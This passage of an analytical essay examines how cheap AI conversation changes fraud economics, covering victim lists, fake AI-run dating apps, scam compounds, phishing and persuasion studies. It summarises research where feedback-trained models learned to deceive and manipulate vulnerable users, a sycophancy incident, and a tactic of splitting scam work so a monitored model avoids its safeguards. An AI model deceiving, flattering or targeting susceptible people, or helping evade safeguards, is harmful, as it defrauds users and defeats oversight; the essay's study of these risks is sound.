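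This kind of sorting leaves its clearest traces on the platform where the first messages arrive. Investigators there can look for accounts that start conversations with many strangers, ask them similar questions about work and family, and abandon most of them after a few replies. Scammers then move the most promising targets to encrypted apps, where the platform can't see them. A bank sees only the last stage, in which a customer makes a small payment to an unfamiliar investment site, gets some money back and then sends much more. Platform data therefore covers nearly everyone the scammers approach, including the thousands they drop, but almost all of the losses appear only in bank data.

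### Buying lists of likely victims

A fraudster who can buy a good ranking of likely victims doesn't need to build one through conversation. The best-documented seller is Epsilon Data Management, one of the world's largest marketing firms. According to the US Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, Epsilon admitted in 2021 that from 2008 to 2017 some of its employees had knowingly sold lists covering more than 30 million consumers to clients engaged in fraud. The clients mailed letters telling recipients they had won a large prize or a personal psychic service and could claim it by paying a fee. Those who paid received nothing of value.

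A jury later convicted two of the employees, and the Justice Department's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* explains how the lists were made. Epsilon collected purchase records from its marketing clients, kept a database of 100 million American households, and used algorithms to predict who would respond to a particular kind of mailing. The two men sold fraudsters the names of people most likely to answer their letters. One was sentenced to ten years and the other to four.

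Such lists help mail fraudsters because every letter, unlike an email, costs money. Suppose a letter costs 50 cents to print and post and a payment nets $50. By the formula for pursuing everyone, writing to the whole population is profitable only if more than 1 person in 101 pays. If only 1 in 500 pays, the fraudster loses money on a general mailing but makes money on a list where payers are more than five times as common.

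One client bought nearly 100 lists and defrauded more than 218,000 people of more than $23.7 million, an average of about $109 each. More than 12,000 of them fell for the scheme more than 20 times each. The victims therefore made at least 458,000 payments, averaging no more than about $52. This mass fraud took small sums, yet it relied on more systematic selection of victims than many romance scams do, so careful selection isn't a sign that losses per victim will be large.

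The case also weakens Herley's Catch-22 about rare victims, which assumes that fraudsters learn only from their own attempts. Epsilon's data came partly from legitimate clients, including charities, and partly from other fraudulent clients, whose paying customers were in effect a list of past victims. Because Epsilon sold to all of them, fraudsters who would never have shared names with one another could benefit from one another's experience.

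Like Epsilon, the marketing company KBM Group acknowledged selling consumer lists to mail fraud schemes, according to a Justice Department announcement carried by Yuma News Now. The Justice Department says up to one million victims will receive compensation from cases against such data suppliers. The cases don't show how much the lists increased the harm, since that would require a comparison with letters the same fraudsters sent to people chosen at random. They also concern printed letters and mostly predate modern chatbots.

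Some fraudsters target people who have already lost money, the group that Herley thought might fall for a second fraud. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found several accounts that used its models to target fraud victims by posing as law firms, real attorneys and American law enforcement. Operators of such recovery scams might buy victims' names or keep records from their own earlier frauds. They could also advertise help with recovering stolen money, and would then need no list because victims would select themselves by responding.

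A purchased list leaves few traces in the messages, because the selection happened before anyone wrote them. Payment records are more useful. A bank can look for customers who make repeated small payments to prize or psychic schemes, or who pay a supposed lawyer soon after reporting a fraud. If many victims of one scheme once gave to the same charity or bought from the same catalogue, their names may have come from the same source. A regulator can also examine whom data companies sell to. Epsilon's employees kept selling to fraudulent clients despite knowing that those clients and similar ones had faced arrests, charges and convictions.

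### Platforms that charge lonely people to talk

A dating service attracts people who want company and expect to talk to strangers, so its operator does not need to seek them out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a China-based studio that used the company's Claude models to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages.

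That is around 94 messages per person, or almost seven a day. Users, who were in the United States, got a limited number of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for messages, video calls and following users on social media. The studio used them mainly to make the apps look genuine. Anthropic's figures show how many people talked to the personas but not how many spent a significant amount.

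When a service charges by the message, even users who never fall in love pay, so the attacker makes money from false positives instead of losing it.

A divorced woman in Cyprus told reporters from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) that she had spent $61,141 on such charges in nearly two years of talking to three male profiles on a site called AmoLatina. Chatting cost one credit a minute and an email cost ten credits, or about $4 if she bought credits in bulk and up to $8 if she didn't. She later concluded that the relationships weren't genuine. Social Discovery Group, whose network includes the site, denies paying models or employing people to chat, and says every profile must represent the real person who uses it.

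Compound workers drop people who keep raising doubts, because continuing the conversation would take time and probably yield nothing. But a platform that earns money from each message has a reason to keep doubters talking. The studio in Anthropic's case tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, and used its real workers for the video calls a bot couldn't make. The women ICIJ interviewed said they received prerecorded videos as reassurance when they questioned whether the men were genuine.

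This evidence doesn't show that the operators singled out the most fragile users. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. The apps could make money from these people without identifying them, by attracting them and charging them for as long as they stayed.

An investigator is unlikely to find the fraud by reading individual chats, since Anthropic notes that neither the deception nor the charging was visible within any single exchange. Business records reveal more. Warning signs include revenue that depends on a few very heavy spenders, profiles that always avoid live contact, and rules that make non-paying members behave like staff. For example, AmoLatina's published policy requires free users to spend at least eight hours a week online and answer 60%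 of chats within ten minutes. This doesn't prove fraud, but it gives a regulator reason to ask who those members are and whether anyone pays them.

Neither source says how common such services are. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and ICIJ began its investigation after an anonymous email from a self-described victim.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Vulnerable people can also be selected without a fraudster. AI companies improve chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that score higher. If the score comes from users' ratings, training rewards whatever gets a thumbs-up, including flattery or lies that users don't recognise.

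In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style chats and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, one told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When the researchers made only 2% of the users vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

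The arithmetic resembles Herley's. A model that manipulated everyone would get higher ratings from 2% of users and lower ratings from the other 98%, so its average score would rise only if each gain were more than 49 times as large as each loss. A model that can tell the two groups apart can manipulate only the vulnerable users and avoid the losses, so manipulation raises its score however few of them there are. Sorting people takes no extra work because the model already talks to everyone.

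The experiment shows that training can make a chatbot target susceptible users, but not that ordinary chatbots do this. Its users were simulated, and real people may give weaker or less consistent clues to their susceptibility. In the best-known real case, the chatbot flattered users in general. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively agreeable. The company's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is evidence that ratings can push a widely used chatbot in a harmful direction, but not that the chatbot had learned to pick out susceptible people.

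Learned targeting would be easy to miss in an audit. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and if 1 user in 1,000 is vulnerable, the chance is 90%. Average satisfaction would look excellent, because the people being manipulated would give high ratings. A better audit would have test users make the same request, vary only how trusting or dependent they seem, and check whether the model's advice changes. Williams and colleagues also found that additional safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

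### How well the profit model fits

Real operators broadly behave as Herley's model predicts. They devote almost no resources to people they know nothing about and save their most skilled staff for the few who already trust them. They also accept that they will lose some people who would have paid. The model is least realistic in assuming a single decision about whom to pursue. A scam compound decides several times whether to keep pursuing someone, with better information after each reply.

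Sorting people by their replies makes rare victims easier to find. In the earlier example, 10 of the 50,000 strangers would pay if the operator pursued them to the end, and a success is worth about 80 times the cost of a failed courtship. A fraudster who had to choose once, using Herley's 90% accurate ranking, would pursue fewer than 40 people and find about one of the ten. The operator who messages everyone and sorts the replies finds five. These figures are invented, but the reason for the difference applies generally. When first contact costs a cent, the operator can afford to message everyone and pursue only those whose replies look promising. Herley's conclusion that a low density of victims protects people is therefore weaker for frauds that begin with cheap messages.

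Repeat victims further weaken the argument, because the model assumes one gain from each viable person. Someone who pays 20 times is worth much more to a fraudster than someone who pays once, so the fraudster can spend longer looking for repeat victims and still profit.

It is harder to tell whether operators stop pursuing targets at the most profitable point, because nobody has followed up the people they dropped to find out how many would have paid. The rules that workers describe look rough. A four-day deadline for making someone fall in love resembles a factory quota more than a calculation of expected return, and supervisors who carry electric batons, as Koorimannil's did, may get a lot of activity that earns nothing. Forced labour also makes conversation less of a burden for the people who decide how many targets to pursue, because much of that burden falls on the workers.

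In romance baiting, mass and targeted persuasion are successive stages of the same operation. The opening messages, like those of a weak bot, reach many people and succeed with few, and they are used to find people on whom skilled staff can spend weeks. Other operations use only one of the two methods or combine them differently. The fake delivery fee scam uses mass persuasion throughout, Okindo's approach to estate agents was selective from the start, and Epsilon's clients chose people carefully and then sent them all mass-produced letters.

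When an operation has several stages, it is more useful to ask which stage limits the number of victims than whether volume or skill does more harm. Sending twice as many opening messages won't produce twice as many victims if workers already have as many conversations as they can handle. In the division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, most of the staff handled conversation, so cheaper conversation could expand the whole operation even if the opening messages and the final sales pitch stayed the same. Insiders told the researchers that cost was still the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than a language model.

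## Estimating what changes when conversation becomes cheap

If conversation takes up most of a fraud gang's labour, a steep fall in its cost should change how many people the gang pursues, and which ones. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. The cost of a *scalable* attack hardly depends on how many people it reaches. *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's article on the paper, explains that once a criminal has the infrastructure, sending 10 million phishing emails costs barely more than sending 5 million. A *non-scalable* attack takes effort for each person, so twice as many targets cost twice as much. Some frauds combine the two. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* describes the Nigerian letter as a scalable email campaign that becomes non-scalable once people reply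 and someone has to manipulate them.

An attacker who targets individuals reaches far fewer people for the same money, so they must take more from each victim to make as much. Suppose a spammer and a con artist each spend $10,000. The spammer emails 10 million people, and 1 in 100,000 loses $200, for a total of $20,000. The con artist spends $50 on each of 200 people and persuades 1 in 20, or ten people. To match the spammer's $20,000, the con artist must take $2,000 from each, ten times what each of the spammer's victims loses.

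Herley concluded that targeting pays only if a few people are worth far more than everyone else and the attacker can identify them. If everyone had $200 to lose, the con artist could never earn as much as the spammer. Wealth and fame are concentrated in a few people, so a targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a technical report from Microsoft Research, notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give access to a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than it is worth.

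Both arguments depend on how much the effort costs. If the con artist's work costs 50 cents per person instead of $50, the same budget covers 20,000 people and yields 1,000 victims, who need to lose only $20 each. By Herley's definition the attack still doesn't scale, because its cost doubles when the number of targets doubles. But it is now cheap enough that people of average wealth are worth pursuing. In the podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, McKenzie discusses a fraud of this kind, in which a fake company takes a programmer through several job interviews, steals their email password along the way, and then reads their email for months to find the best moment to strike. None of this requires a language model, as Goregaokar, a software engineer, points out, but it used to be too expensive to do to ordinary people.

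### Why a bot can afford a believable letter

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied this reasoning to Herley's letters. They argued that fraud had been limited by the labour of talking each person who replied into sending money, not by the number of replies. Scammers therefore used absurd stories, such as a king giving away a fortune, to keep doubters away. A chatbot can talk to the doubters too, so its operator doesn't need to deter them. They added that a language model's habit of confidently making things up, a fault in most uses, helps a fraudster respond to whatever a target says. They expected far more people to fall for a subtle, flexible persuader than for the absurd stories.

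The two invented letters from earlier show how large the reversal could be. When a failed correspondence cost $20, the far-fetched letter earned $380,000 and the plausible one lost $800,000. At 20 cents, the plausible letter earns $1.18 million and the far-fetched one just under $400,000. An operator who switches to the plausible letter raises the number of victims from 200 to 600, and the number of people who correspond with the fraudster but lose no money from 1,000 to 100,000.

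Most staff in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped handled conversation, which supports the claim that labour was the limit. The division also shows that, even without chatbots, a gang can afford to have people write believable opening messages if it forces them to work. Schneier and Raghavan mentioned these captive workers and wondered whether it would be better or worse if gangs no longer needed them.

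### Cutting the cost of a conversation a hundredfold

Herley's model gives a rough estimate of how many more people a fraudster would pursue. In the table, the fraudster has the 90% accurate ranking, a success nets $2,000, the cost of a failed conversation falls from $20 to 20 cents, and the bot is exactly as persuasive as the human it replaces.

| Victim density | Viable people pursued at $20 | At $0.20 | Other people pursued at $20 | At $0.20 |
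|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 99.97% | 18% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 82% | 0.03% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 36% | 0.0001% | 1.5% |

Cutting the cost a hundredfold has almost the same effect on the fraudster's cutoff as making viable people a hundred times as common. The 20-cent figures in the bottom row therefore match the $20 figures for a density of 1 in 1,000.

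Where 1 person in 100 is a viable victim, a human fraudster already pursues most of the viable people, and cheap conversation raises the share pursued by only about a fifth. Where 1 in 100,000 is viable, it raises that share almost 200-fold, so frauds that hardly existed because their victims were too scattered could become worth running. But in a population of 200 million, this adds only about 700 victims, compared with about 125,000 where 1 in 1,000 is viable, so an assessor who looked only at growth rates would worry most about the frauds that add the fewest victims.

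The fraud also takes up the time of many people who lose no money to it. If 1 in 1,000 people is viable, the number of non-viable people the fraudster is willing to talk to rises from 3 million to 128 million. If 1 in 100,000 is viable, it rises from about 240 to 3 million. If each of those 3 million people lost two minutes, their time, valued at $20 an hour, would be worth about $2 million, more than the $1.4 million the fraudster takes from the victims. These figures are upper limits, because most people don't answer strangers, as Chen and colleagues' advertising trial showed.

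Knowing whom to pursue is also worth less when conversation is cheap. Herley assumes that gathering clues about people costs little compared with attacking them, which is reasonable at $20 a conversation but not at 20 cents. At a density of 1 in 1,000, talking to all 200 million people would earn $360 million. Ranking them first would add only about $8 million, or 4 cents per person, so a fraudster who had to pay more than that for the data would do better to talk to everyone. At 1 in 100,000, talking to everyone would lose $36 million, so the fraudster would still need a ranking or bait.

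### Rare victims and varied victims

Herley thought two things protected people when victims were rare, one of which was the Catch-22 that a fraudster needs examples of victims to learn how to find them. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a viable victim, and a fraudster who can't yet rank targets approaches people at random. Collecting 200 examples takes about 2 million conversations, which cost $40 million at $20 each. At 20 cents each they cost $400,000, which is what the 200 victims bring in, so the fraudster breaks even. If only 1 person in 100,000 were viable, the fraudster would still lose $3.6 million collecting 200 examples at 20 cents per conversation.

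A fraudster who has examples to learn from may still rank targets poorly. Herley notes that mammograms, after decades of work and millions of examples, detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of women who don't have cancer. If 1 person in 10,000 were viable, a fraudster with an equally accurate test would have about 690 failures for every success. If each failure cost $20, a success would have to net nearly $14,000 to cover them, but at 20 cents a failure, $138 would be enough. Cheap conversation therefore weakens the Catch-22 mainly by letting a fraudster profit from a mediocre ranking.

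Diversity also protected people, because those who would fall for different stories used to require separate campaigns. In the earlier example with 10,000 viable people in a million, splitting them into 20 kinds cut the number of victims from 3,400 to 196. If conversation costs a hundredth as much, the same split cuts it from about 9,800 to 6,800, a reduction of less than a third. The reduction would be even smaller if the operator could switch stories within a conversation instead of running 20 separate campaigns.

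Together, the 20 campaigns would approach the average person nearly twice. In Herley's extreme case, with 10,000 kinds of fraud that each work on a different 1 in 10,000 people, the fraudster's victims would rise from under 1% of the population to about half. But the campaigns would have to approach each person more than 350 times, and people would stop answering long before then. The model can't represent this because it treats each person's vulnerability as fixed.

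### What a conversation has cost in tests

Twenty cents is a realistic price for a short exchange. Squire's simulated marketplace conversations cost an average of 1.5 cents each, including the buyer's side. The cost per payment was less than half a cent for four of the cheaper models and about 13 cents for Anthropic's Opus, which buyers paid least often. *Game of Phones* (2026) estimates 10 to 30 cents for a call in which a bot keeps a phone scammer talking. That bot is used to defend against scams, but it does the same kind of work, and its test conversations averaged up to 42 turns, depending on the model.

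Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, estimated the cost of a whole romance scam by having AI agents attempt one in an artificial online world with a dating service, a social network and webmail. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), they gave each of 19 models ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the agent emailed its target to ask for a bank transfer, with payment details, and human reviewers checked the automatic scoring. Only 21 of the 190 attempts succeeded, all with open models, which anyone can download and run privately. The successful attempts cost about 20 cents each on average.

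Francis and colleagues conclude that mid-sized open models can cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres. They found that the safety features of the most capable (frontier) models remained effective, and that very small models couldn't run the scam on their own.

The 20 cents covers only model use in successful attempts. EconoTimes gives an average of about 30 cents per attempt, or about $57 for all 190 attempts and $2.70 per success. A fraudster would soon drop the models that kept failing, so the true cost of model use per success probably lies between 20 cents and $2.70. The researchers had also programmed the targets to comply, so the experiment shows what it costs to carry out the steps of a scam, but not how many real people would pay.

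A real courtship lasts weeks and would cost more. A model normally reprocesses the earlier messages before each reply, so a conversation ten times as long can cost up to a hundred times as much, although shortening the history lowers the cost. At that limit, a 20-cent exchange becomes a $20 one, and the bot loses its whole advantage in the worked example.

### Which models fraudsters can use

The good result for frontier models needs qualification because the test included no jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules. Schneier and Raghavan had expected jailbreaks to defeat most safeguards. Operators can also avoid asking for anything obviously criminal. The studio behind the fake dating apps, for example, used Anthropic's Claude, even though it is a closed model that its developer can monitor. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026)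 describes how a chatbot and a human might divide the work of a romance scam. The chatbot would do most of the talking, and the human would take over to direct the victim to a fake investment app, so the model would never process the stage its safeguards were most likely to detect.

Open models remove the need for this. Squire found that the most willing ones routinely invented identities, while closed frontier models tended to refuse or to deal honestly with the buyer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that text models gave limited practical help with fraud, and 88.5% of responses scored low on how easily someone could act on them. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of those came from open models with weakened or missing safeguards. The evaluation scored written answers, so it is more relevant to a fraudster who wants advice than to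 one who wants a bot to talk to victims.

An earlier study, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), predicted that large propaganda operators would end up using open models. It reasoned that a small campaign would accept a monitored service because setting up an alternative wasn't worth the effort. As a campaign grew, evading the monitors would soon cost more than adapting an open model, which the study estimated at $600 in one scenario. Training a model from scratch would be economical only for campaigns of more than 410 million messages. Safeguards on closed models are therefore likely to hinder small or careless operators more than large ones.

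### Forced labour is cheap too

A saving of more than 90% seems to contradict the insiders who told Gressel and colleagues, in interviews that ended in 2025, that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Models have become cheaper since then, but a rough calculation shows why the insiders could have been right. Suppose a captive worker costs a gang $20 a day in food, guards and rent (an invented figure). A worker who chats with 100 people a day, as Koorimannil did, would cost 20 cents per person per day, while one who handled only ten would cost $2 per person.

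The comparison also includes people who work with AI, which can lower the cost of a human conversation and widen the population a worker can approach without replacing the worker. Koorimannil used software built on American AI models, and he told the Associated Press that "everyone is a robot there," referring to the compound. C4ADS also found that compound workers routinely used AI models, including in a translation product.

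Even a tenfold saving would greatly increase the share of viable people pursued. If a conversation in the worked example cost $2 instead of $20, that share would rise from 36% to 82% at a density of 1 in 1,000, and from 0.2% to 5% (about 28-fold) at 1 in 100,000.

### How weak a bot can be

Every target in *Cheap Date?* was ready to cooperate, so the very small models can't have failed for lack of persuasiveness. They failed because they weren't competent enough to complete the task. A bot can be a poor persuader and still make money, but it has to be able to keep a conversation going and complete its task.

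Suppose a bot has that minimum competence but persuades only one in ten of the people a human worker would persuade. The table shows the number of victims in a population of 200 million for this bot, the human, and a bot as persuasive as the human, using the same ranking and the same $2,000 gain.

| People a human could persuade | Human, $20 | Equally persuasive bot, $0.20 | Weak bot, $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
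| 1 in 1,000 | 72,000 | 197,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 700 | 10 |

The human does over four times as much harm as the weak bot when victims are fairly common. When victims are very rare, the weak bot does more than twice as much harm as the human, because it can get through tens of thousands of failed conversations and the human only about 240. An operator with both would use the bot on people the human would never have reached.

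### Costs that stay high

Conversation is only part of what a fraudster pays for. Suppose $15 of the $20 goes on talking and $5 on everything else, such as accounts, phone numbers and supervision. Even if talking became free, each failure would still cost $5. At a density of 1 in 100,000, the share of viable people pursued would rise to 1.6%, about nine times as high as before but far below 36%.

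Accounts are one such cost, because fraudsters must replace the ones that platforms ban. This cost may also be falling. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Human Security that AI is making it much easier to start a *phone farm*, a large collection of phones that one operator controls. The company sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it has a financial interest in the warning, but it also sees a lot of the traffic.

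The last stage of a scam, taking the money, is harder to automate if gangs keep reserving it for their best staff. In the earlier example of a scam compound, keeping everyone in conversation doubled the number of people who reached senior staff, from 10 to 20. A gang with free chatbots would need twice as many senior staff, or would have to trust a bot with the last stage.

Fraudsters also have to move the money. Herley argued that this had long been the real limit on stealing bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need *money mules*, people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. By his account, a mule can take one or two payments before the transfers start to bounce. Stolen passwords therefore sold for a tiny fraction of the balances they gave access to. If a fraudster needs one mule for every two victims, the human in the table who finds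 4 victims needs two mules, while the equally persuasive bot needs about 350 for its 700 victims, and nearly 100,000 if viable people are common.

This limit is looser for frauds that rely on conversation, because the victims make the payments themselves. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), a Senate investigation found that the three largest banks behind the American payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. The money still commonly passes through mules, but criminals recruit many of them with job offers and romance scams, so chatbots could make mules cheaper to recruit too. Chatbots can't make a bank overlook a suspicious new account, and McKenzie explains that banks' checks are partly meant to force criminals to identify themselves or an accomplice. Scammers get around the banks by asking for gift cards or cryptocurrency,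 often sending victims to a Bitcoin machine in a convenience store.

### More fraudsters, same victims

If one gang can buy cheap conversation, its rivals can too. In a talk on the economics of attacks, Herley said that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers everyone's return. In the worked example, at a density of 1 in 100,000, a single gang with 20-cent conversations takes $1.4 million, spends about $590,000 on failures and makes roughly $840,000. If two gangs pursue the same people and split the victims, each makes about $125,000. With three gangs, all of them lose money.

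Competition reduces the gangs' profits before it reduces the harm. Three gangs working the same list would still find all the victims on it, and everyone else on the list would get three times as many approaches. After losing money for a while, some gangs would shorten their lists or give up. Others might look for people no rival had reached, or go back to earlier victims with a new story. Attacks on this scale are also easy to notice, and Herley expected the publicity to attract more competitors and more effort from defenders.

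Forecasts rarely take this crowding into account. *How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams*, by the consulting firm BCG, estimates that the cost of running scams could fall by 90% or more and that the number of successful scams could at least double. Herley's model gives a similar increase, about 2.3-fold, for a 90% cost cut at a density of 1 in 1,000, but only 1.2-fold at 1 in 100 and 28-fold at 1 in 100,000. The model's figures all leave out competition. A single multiplier for all fraud is therefore unlikely to be right for any particular kind.

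Claims that gangs using AI earn more than other gangs call for even more caution, because well-run gangs may be the first to adopt it. If well-run gangs earn $3 million a year, badly run ones earn $1 million, and only the well-run gangs buy AI tools, then AI users will earn three times as much as other gangs even if the tools add nothing to their income. To find out what the tools add, an investigator would have to track gangs' income before and after they adopted AI, and compare it with the income of similar gangs that hadn't yet adopted it.

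## Measuring what skill and personal tailoring add

Whether an operator can make up for weak persuasion with volume depends on how many more people a strong persuader wins over per contact. The cost calculations used an invented figure for this, assuming that a weak bot persuades a tenth as many people as a human does. Experiments can provide measured figures. If a strong persuader convinces 40 people in 100 and a weak one convinces 10, four weak contacts achieve as much as one strong contact, so the weak persuader is better value if each of its contacts costs less than a quarter as much.

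### Tailored phishing emails

A phishing email tries to trick someone into clicking a link, usually to steal a password or money. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people through universities and randomly assigned each to receive one of four kinds of email. The first was a generic email adapted from ordinary spam, and human experts wrote the second. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for each person's work and interests and wrote a personal message. AI also wrote the fourth kind, but the researchers checked these emails and sometimes edited them.

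| Email | People | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| AI alone | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| AI with human checks | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The AI's emails drew 4.7 times as many clicks per person as the generic one. This ratio is very uncertain because only three people clicked on the generic email. By a standard calculation, its plausible range is about 1.5 to 14.

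The experts' result may also be too high. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who got those emails clicked, compared with 38% (five of 13) of the others.

The experts' email was also much less personal than the AI's. According to the team's earlier preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), everyone in that group received the same invitation to join a research project, which would appeal to students and researchers in many fields. The AI emails could mention a recipient's projects and collaborators. If the two kinds of email really are about equally effective, most of the gain comes from knowing what sort of person the recipient is, which takes far less research than a personal profile. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one shared email would work as well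 on a larger, more varied audience.

Click rates would probably be lower in ordinary inboxes, because the participants had signed up for what they thought were targeted marketing emails and so had reason to expect messages from strangers. The generic email also mentioned a seminar, which made it slightly relevant to people at a university. Ordinary spam lacks that relevance, so the gap between it and a tailored email may be larger than the gap measured in the experiment.

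### From clicks to money

The experiment counted clicks on links to a harmless survey. For a click to lead to a loss in a real attack, the person would still have to type in a password or make a payment, and the thief would have to get the money out.

Heiding and colleagues estimated profit as follows:

> profit per email = click rate × share of clicks that pay × $136 − costs

The $136 is an industry estimate of what a successful attack brings in. The researchers found no credible data on how many people who click go on to lose money, so they used the share of visitors to legitimate business websites who become customers. That share has a median of 2.35% and ranges from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries. At the median, one in 43 people who click would lose money. That is one in 79 people who receive an AI email, compared with one in 369 who receive the generic email.

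The table shows the results at the median rate for a fraudster who could otherwise earn the world average wage of $2.25 an hour.

| | Generic | Human experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per email | $0.37 | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Working time per email | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Other costs per email | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Profit per hour, after the wage | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98 |

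The AI and expert emails bring in almost the same amount each, but the AI earns far more per hour because the calculation assumes that it sends 60 emails an hour and the experts only two. However, the experts' click rate came from one email that they sent to the whole group. If they spent half an hour writing it and sent it to 24 people, they would earn about $80 an hour, not far below the AI. The AI's advantage is therefore much larger when each person needs a different email than when the group has a lot in common.

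Counting 15 minutes of work for each generic email is even less realistic, since a spammer writes one message and sends it to millions. Without that time, each email would bring in 37 cents and cost one cent, so a mailing to 10 million people would make a profit of about $3.6 million. Spam is unlikely to be this profitable, especially since phishing was generally unprofitable in an earlier simulation that Heiding and colleagues cite. Either far fewer people click on real spam than the calculation assumes, or far fewer of those clicks make money.

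The calculation also assumes that people who click are equally likely to pay, whichever email they received. But Herley's argument about far-fetched letters suggests that someone who clicks on an obviously dubious email may be easier to defraud. If people who clicked on the generic email were 4.7 times as likely to pay as those who clicked on the tailored one, tailoring would produce no additional victims. A difference of that size is possible, since the ratio of losers to responders in Modic and Anderson's survey was about five times as high for fake auctions as for fake virus scans.

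Building the AI tool adds a cost, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. To recover it, a fraudster would have to email 9,878 people at the median payment rate, 2,832 at the highest and 45,860 at the lowest. A gang could find that many targets in a few large companies. This cost is therefore unlikely to limit tailored phishing to the richest gangs, especially if one gang can sell its tool to others.

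### A week of building trust

Gressel and colleagues ran the romance-scam experiment mentioned earlier, in which 46% of people installed an app when a bot asked and 18% when a human asked. Each of the 22 participants texted for seven days with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. Both partners followed a plan for building trust that the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

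The percentages mean that ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance depends on how many people installed both. It is about 3% if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% if none of them did. Another ten people dropped out of the study. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some participants may simply have preferred the tool.

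The human partners worked at the researchers' university and had six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues think that real scammers, who have months of practice and violent bosses, would do better. But workers in scam compounds handle dozens of conversations at once, which leaves them less time for each person, so it is unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates the AI's advantage over real scammers.

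Much of that advantage seems to have come from the AI's attentiveness. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener". They also gave it higher scores for emotional trust. A bot can give that much attention to thousands of people at once, so the AI offered the personal attention of a targeted operation at close to the cost of a mass one.

Installing an app costs nothing, so we can't infer from the 46% how many people would hand over their savings. The ratio of 2.5 might not hold for larger requests either. Suppose people's willingness to comply follows a bell curve, and having the AI rather than the human as a partner moves everyone the same distance along it. For a request so large that the human persuades only 1 person in 1,000, the AI would persuade about 11. Under these assumptions, skill makes a larger proportional difference as requests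 get larger. But a large request also gives people a reason to consult a relative or their bank, which could reduce the AI's advantage.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

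Because the researchers varied the models and their instructions separately, they could estimate what each change added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several possible replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in closed models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
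| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The differences between strong and weak models were modest. A small open model that can run on a laptop moved people by about 6 points. When a second model chose among its possible replies, this rose to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A propagandist without access to the best models therefore loses less than half of the effect and can recover much of that. Developers' training choices also mattered more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is more than the study's predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

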